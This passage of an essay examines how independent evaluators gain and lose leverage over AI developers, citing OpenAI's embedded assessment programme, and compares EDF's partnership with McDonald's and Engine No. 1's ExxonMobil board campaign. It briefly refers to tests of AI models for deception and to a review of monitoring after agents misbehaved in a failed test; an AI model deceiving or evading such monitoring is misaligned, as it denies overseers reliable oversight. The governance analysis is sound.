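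OpenAI appointed three assessors alongside Apollo, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

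Much of the disagreement is about conversations with staff. Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can ask to speak to others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules protect OpenAI from gossip, but they also make it risky for a worried engineer to tell the assessors about a problem that her managers have missed or ignored.

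OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the August investigation. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to an assessor.

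Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the radio station that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI may do so, since these are the first pilots, but it will decide when.

### Approval that evaluators cannot withhold

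Critics worry that a company can gain credibility from a dependent evaluator, which then has little power to withdraw it. If the evaluator finds a model dangerous, the company can release the model anyway. If the evaluator objects to the terms and leaves, the company can appoint a more agreeable one, and the public may never learn why the first one left. Such an arrangement would be close to Selznick's formal co-optation.

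METR supplied some of the evidence for this worry in a footnote to its August report. It acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which a less candid evaluator under the same pressure would have left out.

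Evaluators can reply that they report what they tested, what they found and what they could not examine, rather than issuing approvals, and leave readers to decide how reassuring that is. They also point to what their access has produced. If METR and Redwood had refused OpenAI's terms in July, the public would have learned how the agents behaved mainly from the company that ran the failed test. Evaluators do not claim that access is enough by itself. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

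This answer is convincing when the evaluator can describe its limits, as in the August investigation. It is much less convincing for the monitoring review, in which METR and Redwood could not reveal the redactions. METR has since proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. An evaluator could also announce, for every major model, whether the developer had given it access. A company that refused would then lose some of the credibility it wanted from the exchange.

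### From permission to a legal duty

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies publicly agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presents its November programme partly as a way of keeping that commitment. But the accord is voluntary, and an evaluator cannot use it to demand access to a company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties on tests. But Not For Private Gain notes that the Frontier Governance Framework, the policy California can enforce, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI could probably stop using outside testers without breaking that policy.

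Illinois is due to introduce an audit requirement in 2028. A legal requirement gives auditors more bargaining power, because a company that turned them all away would then be breaking the law. An auditor can hold out for better terms, knowing that the company must eventually reach agreement with one of them. But the company will look for the least demanding auditor unless the rules also set minimum access, protect the right to publish and make it hard to dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

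A register of auditors, such as California's, lets a state set standards for who may audit a developer, so that the developer cannot hire a friendly firm with no relevant skill. Registration alone does not give auditors access to a company, so it works best alongside a requirement that companies be audited.

Financial auditing shows why auditors' independence needs its own rules. American law already required listed companies to have their accounts audited when Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably make Accenture choose between auditing Anthropic and running a business with it.

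## Two environmental cases: McDonald's and ExxonMobil

Campaign groups had to work out how to examine a company without depending on it long before AI evaluators did. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American group of scientists, economists and lawyers, agreed to study McDonald's waste without taking the company's money. EDF had no formal power over McDonald's, but the company adopted the plan they wrote together. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm, tried to change the oil company ExxonMobil by replacing some of its directors. It won a quarter of the board seats, but ExxonMobil now plans to produce much more oil and gas than it did before the vote.

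### A partnership either side could leave

McDonald's switched from paperboard to polystyrene foam boxes after a study it commissioned in the 1970s favoured plastic. By the late 1980s the foam "clamshell" was a symbol of the throwaway society. GlobaLens' *McDonald's (A)* (1995), a business-school case, describes how groups led by the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste picketed restaurants and got people to post used boxes back to headquarters. Schoolchildren, who were very important customers for McDonald's, founded Kids Against Polystyrene. Burger King was winning praise for its paperboard boxes, and several cities had banned foam food packaging.

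EDF wrote to McDonald's in 1989 asking for a meeting, and in August 1990 they set up a joint task force. Robert Langert, who represented McDonald's packaging buyer on it, later described the work as a witness in a London libel trial. According to McSpotlight's *Day 008* (1994), a transcript of his evidence, four people from McDonald's side and three from EDF spent nearly all their time on it for six months. They worked under these terms:

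- **Money:** EDF accepted none from McDonald's.
- **Advice:** McDonald's did not have to follow it.
- **Publication:** The two sides had not promised a joint report, and each could publish its own view if they disagreed.
- **Name:** McDonald's could not use EDF's name in promotion.
- **Exit:** Either side could leave whenever it wanted.

EDF could not make McDonald's change anything, but it had little to lose by walking out. It depended less on the company's permission than AI evaluators do, since anyone can inspect discarded burger packaging. Access still helped, because EDF's staff worked in restaurants and learned there why a business that relies on fast service could not change its packaging quickly.

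Both sides risked their reputations. Jackie Prince, an EDF scientist on the task force, said EDF worried that other environmental groups would accuse it of "sleeping with the enemy", according to Kellogg's report on a lecture she gave with Langert. Some people at McDonald's did not want to appear to give in to environmentalists. But the company needed a critic the public would believe, and it could not get one by hiring a consultant.

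### The decision to drop foam

Three months into the work, McDonald's told EDF it was about to extend its foam recycling programme from roughly 1,000 restaurants to the whole country. According to WDI Publishing, EDF's director, Fred Krupp, told the president of McDonald's USA, Ed Rensi, that he would publicly refuse to endorse the programme. After several days of argument, McDonald's abandoned foam instead. On 1 November it announced it would switch to paper, starting with the products that used 75 per cent of its foam containers.

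The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* reported the arguments that persuaded the company. Paper wrapping would suit its kitchens just as well and cut packaging bulk by 90 per cent. Recycling bins in restaurants could do little, because customers took 60 per cent of the packages away. EDF also told McDonald's how environmentalists would react to each choice.

This is strong evidence of influence, because McDonald's had a different plan and dropped it within days of EDF's objection. EDF had almost nothing to lose by carrying out Krupp's threat. McDonald's would have been hurt, because the recycling programme was partly meant to satisfy critics, and the critic it had invited in would have been the first to reject the programme. But others had also put pressure on McDonald's. Rensi still maintained that some studies found foam environmentally sound, and said McDonald's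 was changing because customers "just don't feel good about it". The pickets and the children had helped create that feeling before EDF arrived.

The switch may not have done much for the environment. Food-safety rules prevented McDonald's from making the new wrappers out of recycled paper, and EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins* notes that some scientists and environmentalists doubted whether the changes would help at all.

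### Two grams a customer

Nearly 80 per cent of McDonald's waste came from its kitchens and suppliers, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste* (2018). In April 1991 the task force published a joint report with 42 measures, such as smaller napkins, unbleached bags and recycled shipping boxes. According to McSpotlight, Langert testified that the task force had meant only to suggest options, but that McDonald's made them company policy because so many suited its business.

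Over the next ten years, by the partners' own count, McDonald's eliminated 300 million pounds of packaging, recycled a million tons of cardboard and reduced restaurant waste by 30 per cent. The packaging reduction averaged 30 million pounds a year, or about two grams per visit, since about 18 million people visited its American restaurants each day. Customers would hardly have noticed, and the company had no reason to resist.

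It also saved money. Kellogg put the savings at about $1 million by the end of the project, while EDF's 2018 page lists $6 million a year, although the page's title uses the word "billions".

Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the reduction McDonald's would have made without EDF. The company had been trimming its packaging for years, and had made its foam boxes 28 per cent thinner in 1983. The partners' totals also include a decade of ordinary improvements. EDF's clearest effect is still the foam decision, because the alternative was about to go ahead.

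The arrangement outlasted the project. In a joint article, Ruta and Langert (2010), by then executives at EDF and McDonald's, wrote that McDonald's had gone on to nearly 40 other collaborations and that EDF still took no money from the companies it worked with. But McDonald's was still phasing out its remaining foam in 2018, when it promised that all its customer packaging would come from renewable, recycled or certified sources by 2025, as the World Economic Forum's *McDonald's has promised 100% renewable packaging by 2025* (2018) reported. By its own count, it had passed 80 per cent by 2023.

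EDF used the same approach with other companies through a new body, the Alliance for Environmental Innovation. UPS expected the Alliance's work on its packages to save it $1.6 million a year. But Starbucks dropped a greener paper cup after testing it in the market. A company that can leave at any time will probably leave when the greener option is unpopular or expensive.

### Cheap praise and quieter critics

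The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was unimpressed by the McDonald's agreement, and a toxic-chemicals specialist compared it to joining a task force with the Mafia to discuss drugs. Burton (1999) made the most damaging criticism in *Chilling and Gassing with the Environmental Defense Fund*, arguing that the deal gave McDonald's a reputation for responsibility and destroyed the Clearinghouse's campaign just as it was growing. EDF's deputy director, Marcia Aranoff, replied that the Clearinghouse had run an effective campaign that "didn't produce change", and that nobody else had been willing to sit down with the company.

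Both were partly right. McDonald's had little reason to talk until the Clearinghouse embarrassed it, and the Clearinghouse could not redesign a supply chain by protesting. But EDF decided when to settle the dispute, and the people who had created the pressure had no say. The Los Angeles Times' *Ecologists Wooed McDonald's Quietly* objected that the public had no say either, although EDF had only 200,000 members and the question concerned everyone.

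Later research supports Burton's fear that working with one critic can silence others. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) studied 136 environmental groups and 600 American companies. Companies faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits after they collaborated with a group that was well connected in the movement or known for mobilising its grassroots. If a company has improved, its critics may be right to turn to worse offenders. But a company could also reduce the pressure on itself by choosing a respected partner and changing very little.

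*How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation* (Odziemkowska and Zhu, 2025) compared the inventions of companies that climate activists had targeted or worked with to those of similar companies the activists had left alone. Hostile campaigns led companies to invent more, mostly in areas close to what they already knew, while collaboration led them to draw on less familiar knowledge. *Friend or Foe*, an earlier version of the study, found 7 per cent more patent applications after a hostile campaign and 12 per cent more novel patents with collaboration. Both effects were weaker when collaboration followed a conflict, possibly because the companies then wanted a better image more than new ideas. McDonald's also collaborated after a conflict and wanted a better image, but it made real changes too.

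Companies can file patents without running cleaner operations, and the evidence about operations is thinner. *From Collaboration to Capability* (Gandra de Carvalho, Cassânego and colleagues, 2025) found that companies with such partnerships had higher-scoring environmental management teams. But companies that already took the environment seriously may have been more likely to find partners, and a good team can still have little say in decisions. *Cross-Sector Partnerships to Address Societal Grand Challenges* (Stadtler, 2024), a review of research on partnerships, found that scholars studied them in such different ways that their results were hard to combine.

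Hostile campaigns do not reliably reduce pollution either. *The Value of NGO Activism* examined companies that campaigners had accused of misleading environmental claims. Those accused over climate cut their direct emissions by shifting them to suppliers. According to INSEAD Knowledge, direct emissions fell most, by 5.8 to 7.6 per cent, where investors who had signed codes on overseeing companies held many of the shares. The campaigners seem to have succeeded partly by getting shareholders to act, which was also Engine No. 1's approach to ExxonMobil.

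### A financial case against ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1 launched its campaign in December 2020. ExxonMobil lost $22.4 billion that year. Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $40 million. It said that ExxonMobil's shareholders had lost 20 per cent over ten years, even counting dividends, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had nearly quadrupled. It blamed expensive projects with poor returns and a board with too little experience of the energy industry.

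Engine No. 1 presented climate change as a threat to ExxonMobil's profits. If governments and customers moved away from oil, the company could be left with costly fields that nobody needed. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021) described Engine No. 1's claim that ExxonMobil's weak response to climate change put shareholder value at risk. This argument let fund managers, who have to act in their clients' financial interest, support the campaign without declaring themselves environmentalists.

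The campaign made less financial sense for Engine No. 1. It reportedly spent about $12.5 million, but if its directors had added $50 billion to ExxonMobil's market value, its stake would have gained only $10 million, and other investors would have received the rest. The firm was new and may have hoped to recover the cost through the reputation it would gain.

### How the votes added up

Engine No. 1 could cast about one vote in 5,000, so it needed allies. Fortune (2021) lists the pension funds CalPERS, CalSTRS and the New York State Common Retirement Fund among Engine No. 1's public supporters, along with the British asset manager Legal & General. The largest American proxy advisers, which advise investors how to vote, backed at least part of its programme. But the outcome depended on the biggest asset managers. BlackRock and Vanguard together owned about 14 per cent of ExxonMobil, 700 times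 as much as Engine No. 1.

Individual investors owned about 40 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021), and they usually support management. Suppose they voted a third of their shares, all for management, and institutions voted all of theirs. A challenger would then need about 37 per cent of all shares to beat one of the company's candidates. With BlackRock and Vanguard on its side, it would need half of the other institutions' shares, or 80 per cent if those two voted against it.

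The results on 26 May 2021 followed the two managers' choices closely.

| Nominee | Background | BlackRock | Vanguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Goff | Ran the oil refiner Andeavor | For | For | Elected on the first count |
| Kaisa Hietala | Ran renewable products at the Finnish refiner Neste | For | For | Elected on the first count |
| Alexander Karsner | Former US assistant energy secretary | For | Against | Too close to call at first, then elected |
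| Anders Runevad | Ran the wind-turbine maker Vestas | Against | Against | Not elected |

ExxonMobil (2021) announced the first two seats that day. It later estimated that its own nominees had won nine seats and Engine No. 1's had won three (Oil and Gas Online, *ExxonMobil Updates Preliminary Results On Election Of Directors*, 2021). Shareholders also passed two proposals for reports on lobbying.

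Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice helps explain why investors as large as BlackRock and Vanguard joined in. Much of their money is in funds that have to hold every company in an index, so those funds could not sell ExxonMobil however badly it did. Voting was one of the few ways they could object. Engine No. 1 gave them candidates with industry experience and a financial reason to vote for them, but once elected, the directors had fiduciary duties that prevented Engine No. 1 from telling them what to do.

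### ExxonMobil's plans before and after

| | Plans before the vote | Plans in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | $20–25 billion a year to 2025 | About $27–32 billion a year to 2030 |
| Lower-emission investment | $3 billion by 2025 | About $20 billion from 2025 to 2030 |
| Production, in barrels of oil equivalent | Flat at about 3.7 million a day | 5.5 million a day by 2030 |
| Emissions from its own operations | 15–20 per cent less per barrel produced by 2025 | Net zero by 2050, with interim goals for 2030 |
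| Emissions from customers' use of its fuel | No target | No target |

The changes in the months after the vote are the best evidence that the new directors mattered. By the end of 2021, ExxonMobil had raised its planned lower-emission investment to $15 billion over six years, and in January 2022 it announced a goal of net-zero operations by 2050. Spread evenly over the six years, the new budget was about 11 per cent of total investment, up from about 3 per cent. Part of the increase came from widening the definition of lower-emission investment to include cleaning up existing plants. European oil companies had already adopted net-zero goals, so ExxonMobil might have followed them without the new directors.

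The company later raised the lower-emission budget to as much as $30 billion, then cut it by a third in December 2025, citing the market's slow development. The remaining $20 billion is still about 11 per cent of planned investment, so the early gain has largely survived but has not grown as a share.

But ExxonMobil also raised its plans for oil and gas production. It had already dropped a goal of 5 million barrels a day when prices collapsed in 2020, so its early 2021 plan to keep production flat was not a concession to Engine No. 1. In May 2024 it completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a Texas shale producer, for about $60 billion, three times its lower-emission budget for 2025 to 2030. Its production goal for 2030 is now nearly 50 per cent higher than the level it planned before the vote. Most emissions from oil and gas come from burning them, so emissions from customers'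 use of ExxonMobil's fuel would rise by roughly as much, even if its own operations became cleaner.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2021 that ExxonMobil directors were questioning large gas projects in Mozambique and Vietnam. This suggests the board had become more willing to challenge management, but at the end of 2025 the company was still pursuing the Mozambique project.

The three directors could not outvote the other nine, and they may not have wanted to cut production, since they had won their seats by promising better returns. Oil prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and ExxonMobil made a record profit of $55.7 billion that year. A director who had criticised oil projects for losing money then had much less reason to oppose them. Engine No. 1 was not against fossil fuels, and in January 2025 it joined Chevron in a plan to build gas-fired power stations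 for data centres. The new directors probably sped up ExxonMobil's emissions goals and its spending on carbon capture, but there is no good evidence that they changed its plans for oil and gas.

### The coalition comes apart

In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two small shareholders, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, to keep their climate proposal off the ballot. They wanted the company to cut emissions faster, including those from customers' use of its fuel. Similar proposals had won about 28 per cent of the vote in 2022 and 11 per cent in 2023. Companies usually ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, whether they can leave out a proposal, but ExxonMobil went straight to a federal court in Texas.

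The investors withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but ExxonMobil continued the lawsuit. It said activists were abusing the system by resubmitting proposals that shareholders had already rejected. The judge dismissed the claims against Follow This because it was based abroad, then ended the case in June after Arjuna promised not to submit such a proposal again. ExxonMobil got what it wanted without a ruling on whether the proposal was allowed, and other small investors learned that they could have to pay for lawyers if they asked for a shareholder vote.

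None of Engine No. 1's three successful nominees publicly objected to the lawsuit. Hietala and Karsner were on the board throughout, while Goff did not stand for re-election in 2024. CalPERS had voted for all of Engine No. 1's nominees in 2021 (3BL Media, 2021). In May 2024, because of the lawsuit, it voted against every board candidate, including Hietala and Karsner. Shareholders elected all twelve candidates, with an average of about 95 per cent of the vote.

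The large asset managers had become much more cautious by then. BlackRock supported 47 per cent of environmental and social proposals from shareholders in the year to mid-2021, about 4 per cent in 2024 and less than 2 per cent in 2025. Vanguard supported none in the United States in 2024. The managers said that many of the newer proposals were too prescriptive or had little financial value, which was probably true of some. But voting against an oil company had also become a risk to their own business. Republican-led states had withdrawn money from BlackRock, and in November 2024 eleven states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production, which the managers denied.

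ExxonMobil has also made it easier for individual investors to support the board. In September 2025 the SEC's staff accepted its plan to let them give a standing instruction to vote with management, which they can extend to contested elections. If this raised turnout among individual investors' shares from a third to a half, and BlackRock and Vanguard backed management, a challenger like Engine No. 1 would need 87 per cent of the other institutions' shares to win.

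### Packaging and the main product

People go to McDonald's for the food, so the company could change its packaging without changing what it sold. EDF's proposals also saved money and removed an embarrassment. EDF had no formal rights, but this did little harm because McDonald's wanted the problem solved and mainly needed someone credible to help solve it. EDF never asked for anything costly, so this case does not show how McDonald's would have responded. The partnership dealt only with solid waste, while much of McDonald's effect on the climate comes from beef. If EDF had asked McDonald's to sell fewer hamburgers, the company could have used its right to leave the partnership.

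ExxonMobil's history has a similar divide within one company. ExxonMobil reports that it has cut its methane emissions per unit of production by more than 60 per cent since 2016. Methane is the main component of natural gas, so the company can sell some of what it stops from leaking. Environmentalists and shareholders can both support that work, as they could support thinner packaging at McDonald's. They disagree about how much oil and gas ExxonMobil should produce. Engine No. 1's coalition never settled that question, because some members wanted less oil and others wanted better returns from it. They could elect the same directors in 2021 because oil was losing money, but they had no shared position on production once it was profitable again.
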